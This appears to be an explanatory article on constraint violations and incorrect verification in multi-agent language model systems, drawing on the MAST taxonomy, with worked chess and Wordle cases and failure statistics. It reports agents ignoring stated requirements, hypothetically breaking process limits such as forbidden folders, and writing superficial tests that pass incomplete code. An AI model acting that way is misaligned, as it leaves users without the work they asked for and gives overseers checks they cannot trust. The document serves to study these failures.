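# Constraint violations and incorrect verification in multi-agent language model systems

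## What the two failures are, shown in one run

A multi-agent language model system is a team of AI agents that work on one task and exchange messages. Each agent consists of a language model, a prompt that describes its job, a record of its conversation so far and some ability to act, for example by running code, searching the web or changing files. Developers build such teams so that they can split a long job into parts, give each part to an agent with suitable instructions, and have one agent check another's work.

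In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2025) noted that multi-agent systems often do little better than a single agent on popular benchmarks. To find out why, they examined traces, the full records of messages and actions, from seven systems and identified 14 failure modes, which they named the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). Two of these modes are linked in practice. In one, an agent breaks a requirement stated in the task, and in the other, the agent or program that checks the work does so badly. Either can occur alone, but a broken requirement reaches the user only if the check misses it or nobody checks.

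### From the request to the finished result

A run starts with the user's request. The task specification is everything the user states about what the result must be and how the agents may reach it, and each requirement in it is a constraint. The request "Write a chess game for two players that runs in a terminal and needs no extra libraries" contains three explicit constraints. Arguably it also contains the rules of chess, which users don't list because the word "chess" implies them.

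In some systems, an agent called the orchestrator then divides the work during the run. It reads the request, writes subtasks, sends them to other agents (the workers) and collects their results. In other systems, the developer has fixed the division beforehand, and the same stages run in the same order for every request. Both kinds depend on handoffs, messages in which one agent passes a subtask or a result to another. At some point a verifier decides whether to accept the result. The verifier may be another agent, a single call to a language model, or an ordinary program such as a set of software tests.

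The stopping rule comes last and determines whether the verifier's opinion has any effect. Cemri, Pan and colleagues built a variant of ChatDev, a system whose agents play the staff of a software company, in which work ends once the agent acting as chief technology officer approves it. The variant also limits the number of iterations, which prevents an endless loop but allows work to leave the system without anyone's approval. DeepWisdom's *MultiAgent 101*, a tutorial for the MetaGPT framework, uses a simpler rule. The run ends after a set number of rounds, five by default, whatever state the work is in.

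Most systems in the MAST study follow one of three organisations:

- In an assembly line, each agent takes the previous agent's output, adds its own part and passes the whole on.
- In a hierarchy, agents or phases higher up direct the ones below, as when a planner in the coding system HyperAgent sends work to agents that search, edit and run code.
- In a star, one central agent exchanges messages with every worker, and the workers do not talk to one another.

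MetaGPT is the standard example of the assembly line. The paper that introduced it, *MetaGPT* (2023), describes a simulated software firm in which a product manager, an architect and an engineer follow written procedures like those used in human firms. The procedures were meant to make the system more reliable. According to the survey *LLMs Working in Harmony* (2025), naively chained language models tend to produce logical inconsistencies, and one model's invented facts cascade into the next model's work. Fixed procedures should limit these errors.

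They do not remove the problem, since a strict order of stages can leave later agents no chance to question earlier ones. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a forecasting case in which a sequential team arrived at a confident probability although no later stage had checked whether the evidence from earlier stages had any substance. The paper suggests that such pipelines may be prone to verification failures, and predicts that teams whose members all criticise one another will fail more often through communication. This is a hypothesis based on a handful of cases, though it fits the run below.

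### A chess program with rules for one piece

An appendix to the MAST paper includes part of a trace in which a MetaGPT team writes a chess game. The run is labeled with both failures, violating the task specification and incorrect verification.

The coding agent wrote a program whose visible code has rules only for pawn moves. Where the rules for rooks, knights, bishops, queens and kings belong, it left a comment as a reminder that those pieces need rules too. A comment is a note to human readers, and the computer skips it.

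A set of tests followed, each a few lines of code that call the program and compare its answer with the expected one. The tests in the excerpt all check that some move is allowed, and none checks that the program rejects an illegal move. The tests also do not cover the movement restrictions of the pieces whose rules are missing.

As far as the excerpt shows, a program that allowed every move would also pass these tests, so passing them does not show that the program enforces the rules of chess. Two more tests, each with a rook on an otherwise empty board, would have exposed the gap. One would require the program to allow a move along the rook's row, and the other would require it to refuse a diagonal move. A program with no rule for rooks treats both moves alike, so it would fail one of the two tests.

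The agent naming and the log format in the trace match the example team in the MetaGPT tutorial. That suggests the same set-up without proving it. In the tutorial the work goes like this:

1. A coder reacts to the user's request and writes the code.
2. A tester reacts to the code and writes five tests for it, with all earlier messages in view.
3. A reviewer reacts to the tests and writes one critical comment about their coverage and quality.

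No step runs the tests. The reviewer's comment prompts the tester to try again only if the developer adds an optional setting, which DeepWisdom leaves as an exercise. No agent can reject the program either, so the team has a tester and a reviewer but, strictly speaking, no verifier.

The published trace is an excerpt that omits the body of a function called `move_piece`. That function could contain further rule checking, although the label implies that Cemri, Pan and colleagues found nothing that made up for the gap. The excerpt also shows no test results, so it is unknown whether anybody ran the tests.

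### What the two labels cover

In MAST, the first digit of a failure mode's number gives its category, which is 1 for specification, 2 for dealings between agents, and 3 for checking and ending the task. A constraint violation is FM-1.1, "disobey task specification", in which an agent or system fails to follow a task's constraints, guidelines or requirements. Despite the word "disobey", the failure need not be deliberate. FM-1.1 also covers an agent that misunderstands an ambiguous instruction or lacks the skill to apply a clear one. The chess coder's own comment suggests that the agent noticed the rules were missing and moved on, but the label would also apply if it had forgotten them.

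Incorrect verification (FM-3.3) is a failure to adequately validate or cross-check crucial information or decisions during the run. It covers more than a verifier accepting a wrong result, because an agent can cross-check inadequately without ever giving a verdict. The chess run gets this label because its check misses most of what makes a chess program correct, though the excerpt doesn't show anyone declaring the program correct.

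Later papers use the label FM-3.3 differently. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), on language models that carry out investigations, shortens it to an agent that "incorrectly validates erroneous output", which requires the agent to approve a wrong result. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) proposes a separate taxonomy for agents that keep their internal states private from one another, and names FM-3.3 as the closest existing mode to its "detection without consequence". Judging by the name, the agent in that mode notices the fault but nothing is done about it, so the check itself may have been sound. Anyone comparing counts of FM-3.3 across papers should first find out which of these the annotators counted. A usable middle reading is that a check took place but reached the wrong verdict or did not adequately test what mattered.

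Three other modes lie close enough to cause confusion, and small changes to the chess run show where they part.

An agent breaks its role (FM-1.2) when it abandons the responsibilities its prompt assigns and, typically, behaves like another agent. If the chess tester had rewritten the program when its job was to test it, that would be FM-1.2, even if the new program had been flawless and satisfied the user. The developer assigns roles to organize the team, while the user specifies the task, so an agent can break its role without violating the task specification, or the reverse.

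Premature termination, FM-3.1, means the team ends its work before it has exchanged the necessary information or met its objectives. If the run had stopped after the coder's message, FM-3.1 would describe it well. A stopping rule that counts rounds can cause this even when no agent misjudges anything. Both labels can also apply to the same run, because in a system that stops upon approval, a verifier's mistaken approval ends the work too early.

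FM-3.3, "incorrect verification", is hardest to distinguish from FM-3.2, "no or incomplete verification", in which the team omits all or part of a proper check. Cemri, Pan and colleagues illustrate FM-3.2 with another chess program, this one from ChatDev. It passed superficial checks such as compilation (translating source code into a form the computer can run) but still contained bugs, because no check compared it with the rules of chess. The MetaGPT run differs only slightly, in that an agent wrote tests about moves but left out most of the rules. That could also be called incomplete verification, especially if nobody ran the tests. Two careful annotators could easily disagree here, so a combined count of FM-3.2 and FM-3.3 is probably more reliable than separate counts.

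### Constraints on the result and constraints on the way to it

Some constraints concern what the user receives. Cemri, Pan and colleagues describe a case in which ChatDev had to write a version of Wordle, a game in which the player guesses a five-letter word. The program drew its words from a small fixed list. When they made the request more explicit and ruled out a fixed list, ChatDev again produced a program with one. "No fixed word list" is an outcome constraint, meaning that the evidence of a breach is in the finished product. Someone who plays a single game would not notice the breach, but someone who reads the source code would find the list. A verifier can therefore check outcome constraints from the product alone, provided that it looks at the right part.

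A process constraint limits how the agents may work. Examples are "do not touch this folder", "ask me before you send any email" and "spend no more than ten dollars". An agent told to stay out of a folder might open a file there, copy a useful function and deliver a program that passes every test. The program could be identical to the one a compliant agent would have written, so no inspection of it would reveal the violation.

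The evidence for such a breach has to come from elsewhere, usually the trace or an operating system log. A verifier can sometimes widen what it treats as the result, for example by comparing the folder before and after the run. This catches edits, but misses files that the agent only read and edits that it later undid. Even a perfect check at the end comes too late to prevent an irreversible action, such as sending an email.

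FM-1.1 does not distinguish between violations of constraints on the process and violations of constraints on the finished product. Annotators who read whole traces can in principle find both, but a benchmark that grades only finished products will record a breach of a process constraint as a success.

### Approval, refusal and no answer

A verifier makes a false acceptance when it approves a wrong result and a false rejection when it rejects a correct one. To identify either error, we need to know which results are correct from a source other than the verifier, such as a reference answer or a careful human judgement.

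The two errors need separate rates, each with its own denominator. Suppose a verifier checks 100 results, of which 20 are wrong. It approves 5 of the wrong ones and rejects 8 of the 80 correct ones. Its false acceptance rate is 5 out of 20, or 25%, and its false rejection rate is 8 out of 80, or 10%. The user sees only the 77 approved results, about 6.5% of which are wrong. The verifier's overall accuracy is 87%, but that figure doesn't show any of these rates. Accuracy can also make a poor verifier look good, since one that approved everything would score 80% on the same results without catching any errors.

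Sometimes the verifier gives no verdict, because the call to its model times out or the model replies in a form that the surrounding program cannot read. This abstention differs from a rejection because it carries no information about the result. If the developer's code treats an abstention as approval, the system releases unchecked work as if it had been checked. If the code treats it as a rejection, a network fault can cause a correct answer to be rejected, and anyone who later counts the rejections will attribute this one to the verifier's judgement. In a team built like the one in the MetaGPT tutorial, where no step runs the tests and the run ends after a fixed number of rounds, abstention is the normal case, and the end of the last round serves as approval.

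## How often the two failures occur in recorded runs

The chess run shows that a broken requirement and an inadequate check can occur together, but not how common either is. Later papers usually quote figures from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025). The first version, published in March 2025, included a count that was enlarged in two later versions. In the third version, constraint violations (FM-1.1) make up 11.8% of all failure labels and incorrect verification (FM-3.3) 9.1%.

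The percentages for the 14 failure modes add up to 100, so each is a share of the labels that annotators assigned. One run can carry several labels, so a share of 9.1% does not mean that 9.1% of runs contained incorrect verification. The figures' reliability depends on who assigned the labels and which runs they read.

### How Cemri and colleagues built the taxonomy

Cemri and colleagues identified types of failure using grounded theory, a social science method in which researchers derive categories from the material instead of testing a hypothesis fixed beforehand. Six experts read about 150 traces, which averaged over 15,000 lines of text each. They named each kind of failure they found and compared new names with earlier ones until further traces revealed nothing new. One example under FM-1.1 is a ChatDev run in which the user asked for a chess game that accepts standard notation such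 as "Qd4", but the finished program required pairs of coordinates.

The 14 failure modes exclude faults that a single call to a language model also produces, such as repeated text, so they do not cover everything that can go wrong in a run.

The traces came from five systems, which Cemri and colleagues picked for their variety:

- AG2, a framework for building agent teams, solved school mathematics problems and succeeded on 84.8% of them.
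- MetaGPT wrote small programs and succeeded on 66.0%.
- HyperAgent repaired faults in existing software and succeeded on 25.3%.
- ChatDev wrote small programs and succeeded on 25.0%.
- A team built for the AppWorld benchmark did chores across simulated apps, such as an e-mail service and a music player, and succeeded on 13.3%.

A varied sample is good for discovering kinds of failure but less good for estimating how often each occurs, because nobody knows whether these five systems resemble the ones people use.

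Three annotators then tested whether the definitions were clear enough for different people to apply in the same way. Raw agreement would have flattered them, because most failures are absent from most traces. Suppose two people read 100 traces and each finds a certain failure in 10 of them. If both had picked their 10 at random, they would still agree on about 82 traces, mostly by answering "absent". Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

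κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If the two people agree on 94 of the 100 traces, κ is (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.67. κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Cemri and colleagues follow a convention in which values above 0.8 count as strong agreement.

In the first round, the three annotators labelled five traces and reached a κ of 0.24. They discussed their disagreements, then split, merged and rewrote failure modes until they agreed on those five traces. They reached 0.92 on five new traces and 0.84 on another five. The published figure of 0.88 equals the average of the last two rounds, so it was apparently calculated from ten traces, although the paper's introduction mentions 15.

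Agreement among the three annotators rose from 0.24 to 0.92, probably both because the definitions became clearer and because the annotators learned each other's habits while rewriting them. A harder test would be to have a newcomer label runs using only the written definitions, but Cemri and colleagues do not report one.

The boundary between the two verification modes changed as the taxonomy developed. An early draft, still visible in a diagram of the method, lists "weak verification" as 3.2 and "no or incorrect verification" as 3.3. In the final list, runs with no check fall under 3.2. The appendix of the first version also numbers both modes FM-3.3. Comparisons of labels across versions need to account for these differences.

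### A language model assigned most of the labels

Reading traces of this length takes people a long time, so Cemri and colleagues built an LLM annotator, a language model that labels traces in place of a human. They gave OpenAI's o1 the definitions of all 14 modes together with examples, and compared its labels with those of the experts:

| Set-up | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
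| o1 with definitions only | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| o1 with definitions and examples | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Precision is the fraction of o1's failure labels that matched the experts', and recall is the fraction of the experts' failure labels that o1 also found. When given examples, o1 missed nearly one in four of the failures the experts had found, and about one in six of its own labels did not match theirs. The accuracy of 94% is much higher because it also counts the cases in which o1 and the experts agreed that a failure was absent. The agreement expected by chance alone, calculated from the accuracy and κ, is about 74%.

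These two kinds of error partly cancel out in the total count of failures. Dividing recall by precision shows that o1 assigned about 92% as many labels as the experts did, so the total may be roughly right even though many individual labels are wrong.

The same reasoning does not apply to a single mode. According to the paper's introduction, the test covered ten traces, but the methods section links it to the third round of agreement, which had only five. Even ten traces with 14 modes each give 140 yes-or-no decisions, and the published scores imply that the experts answered "yes" in only about 20 of them. That is one or two positive cases per mode, too few to tell whether o1 recognises FM-3.3 reliably.

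The count of FM-3.3 will be too low if o1 tends to overlook the same things as the verifier. To assign the label, o1 has to notice that a check was inadequate, which usually means spotting the error that the verifier missed. FM-1.1 may be easier to label when the user stated the constraint explicitly, because o1 can then compare the request with what the agents did.

After the test, Cemri and colleagues used o1 to label the remaining traces. The percentages in the paper's first version therefore come mostly from a language model, although human experts had read the same traces to build the taxonomy. The third version expanded the collection to 1,642 traces from seven systems. At that size, the percentages depend almost entirely on the model's labels, and a check on ten traces is weak evidence that those labels are accurate.

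### Why the shares changed between versions

The shares of both failures fell after the first version and then rose a little:

| Version | Material | Constraint violation (FM-1.1) | Incorrect verification (FM-3.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 151 traces, five systems | 15.2% | 13.6% |
| Second | over 200 tasks, seven systems | 10.98% | 6.66% |
| Third | 1,642 traces, seven systems | 11.8% | 9.1% |

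In the first version, FM-1.1 was the most frequent failure mode. Gradient Flow's newsletter article *Why Your Multi-Agent AI Keeps Failing* brought the first count to practitioners and described incorrect verification as "surprisingly common (13.6%)". A reader could easily mistake that figure for a share of runs.

The percentages published in the first version can be used to estimate the share of runs with each failure. All 14 match whole-number counts out of 382 labels, the smallest total that fits. With that total, FM-1.1 has 58 labels and FM-3.3 has 52. If each trace received a given label at most once, 58 of the 151 traces (38%) contained a constraint violation and 52 (34%) contained incorrect verification. Both figures are far higher than the published shares of labels. They include o1's labeling errors and describe only these 151 traces.

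Shares of labels can change for reasons unrelated to verifiers, so the table doesn't show that verifiers got better and then worse again. In the first version, FM-3.3 has 52 labels, or 13.6% of the total. If the annotator had also found 100 more cases of needlessly repeated steps in the same traces, that share would have dropped to 10.8%, even though the number of bad checks was the same.

The mix of systems in a collection also affects a failure's share of the labels. Cemri and colleagues found that problems between agents were less common in AG2 than problems with specification or verification, while in ChatDev verification problems were the least common of the three. If FM-3.3 made up 5% of the labels from one hypothetical system and 20% from another, its share would be 12.5% in a collection with equally many labels from each. If three quarters of the labels came from the first system,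 the share would be 8.75%, although neither system had changed.

The second version added two more systems, and the third added many more traces. Changes in how the annotators understood the failure modes may also have contributed to the shift. The published shares are not enough to separate these causes.

*Maat* (2026) presents a method for checking agents' work against fixed contracts and maps its mechanisms to MAST modes. It omits the mode-level frequencies because they differ between revisions, and quotes only the figures for the three broad categories, which seems sensible. In all three revisions, however, both failures are common enough to appear in the counts, and constraint violations have the larger share.

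### The runs behind the totals

Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026), in *MASIF*, reanalyzed 1,048 traces from the MAST collection, leaving out those they could not reproduce or whose outcome they could not verify. AG2 produced 597 of the 1,048, or 57%, all on mathematics problems or exam questions. HyperAgent produced 223, and Magentic-One, a team that browses the web and reads files, produced 165. ChatDev and MetaGPT, the two simulated software companies that supply many of the best-known examples, produced only 63 between them. The full collection may be balanced differently, but a pooled percentage from a set like this one would mostly reflect AG2's results.

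Only 183 of the 1,048 runs succeeded. On GSM-Plus, a set of altered school mathematics problems, 44 of 223 AG2 runs succeeded, or about 20%. In the first version of the MAST paper, AG2 solved 84.8% of the problems it attempted from the same benchmark. The later traces come from both GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but this partial difference in models hardly explains so large a gap. More likely, failed runs are heavily over-represented, either in MAST or in the part that Huang and colleagues kept. Developers can't use a collection of this kind to find out how often a bad check will occur in ordinary use.

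In these traces, Huang and colleagues also counted what they call "implicit failures", local errors that did not individually decide how the run ended. On MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exam questions, they found 33 in 21 MetaGPT runs and one in 42 ChatDev runs. Both systems used GPT-4o, so on these counts alone MetaGPT's organisation looks far more prone to error.

For a later experiment, Huang and colleagues produced new runs with a newer model, Qwen3.6-27B. They counted 176 errors in 100 ChatDev runs and 145 in 100 MetaGPT runs, so ChatDev no longer had the advantage. Part of the change may come from how they chose the runs, because the experiment needed runs with an error to repair. Still, a comparison that reverses with a new model and a new sample doesn't show much about the two systems.

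The models compared in MAST are also old. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025, and their makers have long since replaced them with much stronger models. The MAST counts therefore can't show how often agent teams fail today.

### Both failures also appear in successful runs

If the labels captured what ruins a run, they should be more frequent in failed runs than in successful ones. The third version of the MAST paper allows a small test of this with MetaGPT. There Cemri, Pan and colleagues found the following frequencies:

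| Label in MetaGPT runs | Successful runs | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint violation (FM-1.1) | 33.3% | 16.7% |
| Incorrect verification (FM-3.3) | 16.7% | 27.8% |

Incorrect verification behaves as one would expect. Constraint violations do the opposite and are twice as frequent in the runs that succeeded.

The samples are small, however. If these are percentages of runs, the last column is consistent with 18 failed runs, of which three had a constraint violation and five had incorrect verification. The middle column is consistent with six or twelve successful runs. With so few runs, relabeling one or two would remove either difference. The table is a reason to doubt that FM-1.1 predicts failure, but it is not evidence that breaking constraints helps.

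A successful run can still be labeled FM-1.1 for several reasons. The benchmark may not test the constraint that the agent broke, particularly if it is a process constraint. The agent may have broken the constraint early and repaired the damage before the end. Or o1 may have mislabeled the run, as about one in six of its labels was wrong in the test against the experts. The first case is the most troubling for a user who cares about the constraint, because the run counts as a success even though they didn't get what they asked for.

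*MASIF* examines the same question with a larger sample. Huang and colleagues combined their MAST traces with 780 new ones, in which agents navigated websites or did research online, and had Gemini 3.1 Pro check each step for local errors. They found at least one implicit failure in 140 of 258 successful runs (54.3%) and in 1,181 of 1,570 failed runs (75.2%). The count for failed runs excludes errors that decided the outcome, so the real difference in errors between the two groups is larger than these percentages show.

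Very few of the errors look like constraint violations. The nearest type, "misunderstanding", makes up 2.8% of the total and covers agents that misread their task, role, constraints or operational setting. This is compatible with the 11.8% in MAST because Huang and colleagues counted individual steps and included only non-decisive errors. Some broken constraints could also fall under their other types, such as failed tool use (24.5%) and wrong action (23.0%). Omitting a required detail, for example, counts as "incomplete action" (9.1%).

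Huang and colleagues also recorded what happened to each of the 3,044 errors afterwards, and this bears directly on verification:

| What happened to the error | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| It had no important effect, or ended in a retry or a timeout | 1,114 | 36.6% |
| The same agent corrected it | 619 | 20.3% |
| It went uncorrected into later work | 536 | 17.6% |
| The same agent found a way around it | 435 | 14.3% |
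| The orchestrator changed course | 298 | 9.8% |
| Another worker repaired it | 42 | 1.4% |

Agents corrected or avoided their own errors about three times as often as an orchestrator or another worker intervened. Repair by another worker, which a reviewer is supposed to provide, was rare. In one MetaGPT run, the reviewer did notice that the tester's code would crash and sent back a corrected version. These figures do not measure how well reviewers work, since some of the systems have no reviewer and many of the errors never reached one.

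Uncorrected errors made up 22.7% of the errors in successful runs and 17.2% of those in failed runs. An error that passes into later work therefore does not always spoil the result, or at least not the part that the benchmark checks.

Two human annotators both reviewed 73 of the errors that Gemini labeled, and each independently accepted 64. It is less clear how many errors Gemini missed, because the same audit of 45 traces found 21 more but the annotators agreed on only five of them. Huang and colleagues also had three other models relabel 90 of the traces. About 31% of the errors that Gemini reported in those traces had support from fewer than two of the other models, mostly because the models disagreed about where one error ends and the next begins. The prevalence figures are probably more reliable than the exact number of errors per run.

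### MAST labels on newer systems

Later work suggests that verification remains a weak point, though few studies can be compared directly with the original counts. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) studies systems that learn when to consult a stronger model, and applies the 14 modes to their failed runs on SWE-bench, where agents repair real software, and on τ²-bench. The most common errors were incorrect verification and "ignored agent input" (FM-2.5), where one agent disregards what another told it. On SWE-bench, verification failures remained common under every arrangement tested, so better access to advice did not eliminate them.

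The labels in *Ask Your Advisor* reached 87.5% agreement on the main failure of each run. The paper compares this with the original MAST annotator's 94% accuracy, but that figure comes from separate yes-or-no decisions, most of which have the easy answer "absent". Choosing the one main failure out of 14 is harder, so 87.5% may well be the better performance.

Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, applied MAST to ITBench, a benchmark that tests agents on operating computer systems. The agents sort incidents by urgency, search logs and act on Kubernetes, which runs and manages programs across many servers. In an earlier post on the same project, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) explained that developers can't learn what to fix from a single success rate. The team wanted to turn each trace into a "failure signature" that would show what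 to fix.

Such signatures are useful for finding faults, but testing whether a mode predicts failure also requires labels on successful runs. If incorrect verification appeared in 60% of a system's failed runs and 60% of its successful ones, it would have no value as a warning. *Ask Your Advisor* analyzes only failed runs, so it can't rule out this possibility. The MetaGPT comparison includes both groups, but far too few runs.

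Both failures also occur when an agent works alone. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) adapts MAST to single agents that operate a computer through its screen. It drops the modes that require several agents, such as breaking a role, but keeps constraint violation. It also merges incorrect and incomplete verification into one category, which avoids the unclear boundary between FM-3.2 and FM-3.3.

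*Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) instead derives a new list of failures for each kind of task. For a system called SWE-agent on SWE-bench, this produced 30 failure types, and the dominant ones included shallow validation and mistakes about the root cause of a fault. This list was derived separately from the original 14 modes, so it is somewhat stronger evidence that poor checking is among the main failures than another count with the same labels would be.

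Other changes to the list of modes make comparison harder, because counts from one list cannot be converted into counts from another. *MAADBench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting abnormal behaviour in multi-agent systems, adds categories for the abilities of single agents and for errors that spread. Two of the added modes, faulty reasoning and error propagation, dominated with all five language models tested, so the original modes make up a smaller share of the count. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* matches its own modes to the nearest ones in MAST and describes the match as approximate. Its closest match to FM-1.1 is "scope distortion", a narrower failure in delegating work.

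### Which error gets the blame

Some researchers study failure attribution, the narrower question of which agent caused a run to fail and at which step. The answer is usually a single "decisive" error, which appeals to developers because it shows them where to start. Methods range from asking a language model to read the trace to building a graph of causes and effects.

Attributing each failed run to its earliest decisive error can leave incorrect verification almost entirely out of the count. Suppose a worker breaks a constraint at step 5 and the verifier approves the result at step 12. The run would have succeeded if the worker had obeyed the constraint, or if the verifier had rejected the result and the worker had then repaired it. Both errors were therefore decisive, but the count includes only the one at step 5.

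Labeling each failed run only by its earliest decisive error leaves out every false acceptance, because an earlier step must have produced the wrong result that the verifier accepted. Suppose a worker made the first mistake in each of 100 failed runs, and a verifier then approved the result in 70 of them. Labels that record every failure would show 70 cases of incorrect verification, while labels that record only the earliest decisive error would show none. A developer who saw only the second count might try to improve the workers and leave the verifier alone, although a better verifier could have stopped up to 70 of the failures. The earliest-error rule can count false rejections, since a verifier that rejects a correct result can make the first mistake itself.

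*MAADBench* has a fixed rule of this kind. A program converts each failed action into a MAST mode. It records a constraint violation when an agent doesn't make a required tool call, and incorrect verification when the observing agent disagrees with the correct answer. But once any action on a puzzle has failed, the program records every later failure on that puzzle as "error propagation" instead. An observer's error that follows a worker's mistake is therefore never counted as incorrect verification (FM-3.3). Error propagation dominates the results partly because of this rule.

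Cemri and colleagues rejected the argument that every failure is ultimately a failure of verification because a team with a perfect verifier could detect and avoid them all. Verification is often the last chance to catch an error, but poor specifications, design and communication also contribute to failures, and developers can improve each of them. Even a perfect verifier wouldn't prevent every failure, because a team may detect an error it can't repair. It would at least keep the team from presenting a wrong result as correct.

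The second version of the MAST paper tends to attribute a failure to the place where the error began. Applied strictly, this rule would exclude the verifier's failure from the count whenever a worker made the first mistake. The annotators labelled the chess run for both the missing rules and the inadequate tests, so they did not apply the rule that strictly. The MAST counts therefore include some verifier failures that followed another agent's error, but perhaps not all of them. If some are missing, the published share of FM-3.3 is too low.

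The two failures probably occur together more often than chance would produce, but the published evidence is indirect because it covers broader categories than FM-1.1 and FM-3.3. In the first version of their paper, Cemri and colleagues calculated the correlations between their three categories of failure across runs. The correlation between specification failures and verification failures was 0.52, and the other two were 0.43 and 0.44. They did not consider any of these particularly strong, and suggested that one failure may set off another. Long or difficult runs could produce the same pattern by giving every kind of failure more opportunities to occur.

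*Ask Your Advisor* labels every failure present in each failed run and separately marks one as the main failure. This takes little extra work and shows both how often a verifier erred and how often the annotator considered that error the main one.

An experiment in *MASIF* casts doubt on the idea that a run has one decisive error at all. Huang and colleagues took errors that had supposedly not decided the outcome, restored the state of the run at that point, replaced the faulty step with a correction written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, and let the team continue. As a control, they restarted from the same point with the faulty step unchanged. They then compared how many failed runs ended in success:

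| System and benchmark | Faulty step unchanged | Faulty step corrected |
|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT, exam questions (MMLU) | 1.0% | 47.2% |
| AG2, exam questions (MMLU) | 1.0% | 42.0% |
| ChatDev, exam questions (MMLU) | 8.0% | 35.8% |
| AG2, olympiad problems | 28.0% | 51.0% |
| AG2, altered school mathematics (GSM-Plus) | 42.1% | 49.4% |
| Magentic-One, web and file tasks (GAIA) | 2.7% | 7.6% |
| MrlX, online research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 9.5% | 5.8% |

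In the first four rows, correcting a "non-decisive" error rescued many more runs than restarting alone. In the last three, the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance. Part of the large effect may come from the model that wrote the corrections. On a multiple-choice question, a capable model that rewrites one step may come close to supplying the answer, and the run would then succeed more because of that help than because the error was fixed. Even so, the claim that a single step decided these runs is hard to defend, because changing another step so often reversed the result.

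In the control runs on GSM-Plus, 42.1% of the failed runs succeeded when the team continued again from the same point with the error still in place. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same state can lead to success one time and failure the next. An error in such a run makes failure more likely but not certain. Measuring how much the error matters would require restarting the run many times with and without it, which takes much more work than reading the trace once.

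A benchmark can also test whether a method finds every error in a run, rather than a single cause of the failure. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) tests a verifier on TRAIL, a set of 148 agent traces in which annotators marked 841 errors of 21 kinds, or between five and six per trace. One score is the fraction of marked error locations that the verifier finds. A stricter score also requires it to identify the kind of error at each location. A worker's constraint violation and the later approval of its result can count as separate errors, so a verifier that finds only the first loses credit for the second.

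## Why an agent breaks a constraint it was given

A constraint violation label records that an agent broke a requirement, but not why. Sometimes the agent never received the constraint because a handoff left it out. Agents also break constraints that appear in their own prompts, and better handoffs can't prevent those violations.

Cemri and colleagues name three causes of constraint violations: flaws in how the system organises its agents, a poor prompt from the user, and limits of the underlying language model. Because of these limits, a model may misread the constraint, in which case clearer wording can help, or it may understand the constraint and still break it.

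Even simple instructions can produce the second problem. Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o short writing tasks with one extra instruction each. GPT-4o included required keywords in 98% of cases, but met requirements on the number of sentences in only 73%. The model probably understood the sentence requirement but had trouble keeping count while it wrote.

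### The Wordle program and its fixed word list

Cemri and colleagues attribute much of the problem to system design. Their main example is the Wordle game mentioned earlier. The first request asked ChatDev for "a standard wordle game". The second was more explicit and ruled out a fixed word list, but ChatDev used one anyway, and the program contained new errors. From this, they infer that the fault lies in how the system is designed to interpret specifications.

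The comparison doesn't support that inference, because the prompt changed but the model and the system did not. The result does suggest that vague wording wasn't the only cause. Separating the effects of the model and the system would require giving the second prompt to the same model working alone, preferably many times. If the model still wrote a fixed list, ChatDev's organisation would not be the main cause.

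The request is also harder than it looks, because the original Wordle used a fixed list of answers, which makes "standard" and "no fixed list" hard to satisfy together. A program without a list needs another source of real words, such as an online dictionary, and the agents may not have thought of one.

Another experiment by Cemri and colleagues gives better evidence that design matters. They rewrote the prompts that describe the agents' roles in ChatDev and kept the users' requests and the model (GPT-4o) the same. The success rate rose from 25.0% to 34.4%, or from 8 to 11 of the 32 tasks. The new prompts let only senior agents end a discussion and told the verifier to look for unusual cases, so the improvement may have little to do with how the agents read constraints.

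The appendix to the MAST paper contains a more direct comparison. Cemri and colleagues ran ChatDev and MetaGPT with two open models, 100 times for each combination, and counted constraint violations (FM-1.1):

| Model | ChatDev | MetaGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 35 | 12 |
| CodeLlama-7b | 76 | 94 |

Changing the model changed the number of violations by 41 in ChatDev and 82 in MetaGPT. Changing the system had a smaller effect. MetaGPT had 23 fewer violations than ChatDev with Qwen, but 18 more with CodeLlama. Its organisation seems to help a model that can follow its procedures and hurt one that can't. CodeLlama is a much smaller and older model than Qwen, so the table probably exaggerates how much the choice of model usually matters. Even so, it is hard to conclude from these numbers that system design is the main cause.

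### Many constraints at once

An agent can be quite reliable on each constraint and still break at least one of them in most runs. If it keeps each of n constraints with probability p, and the outcomes are independent, the probability that it keeps them all is

P(all kept) = pⁿ

With 20 constraints and p = 0.98, the agent keeps all of them in 67% of runs. With p = 0.95, it does so in only 36%. To keep all 20 in 90% of runs, it would need to keep each one about 99.5% of the time.

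Harada and colleagues tested the doubtful assumption that a model follows each instruction independently of the others. They gave language models between one and ten compatible instructions for the same writing tasks and used a program to check every answer. They then predicted how often a model would follow all ten by multiplying its success rates on the individual instructions. The predictions were off by an average of 34 percentage points when those rates were measured one instruction at a time, but by only 2 points when they were measured while the model was handling ten instructions.

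GPT-4o followed a single instruction in 94% of cases. Multiplying that rate across ten instructions gives an estimate of about 54% (0.94¹⁰) for following all ten, but the model did so in 21% of cases. Its success rate per instruction had dropped to 85% with ten instructions, and 0.85¹⁰ is about 20%. In this test, multiplying the rates gives a reasonably good estimate, provided that they come from prompts as crowded as the real one. A developer who tests each constraint separately will overestimate how often the model follows all of them.

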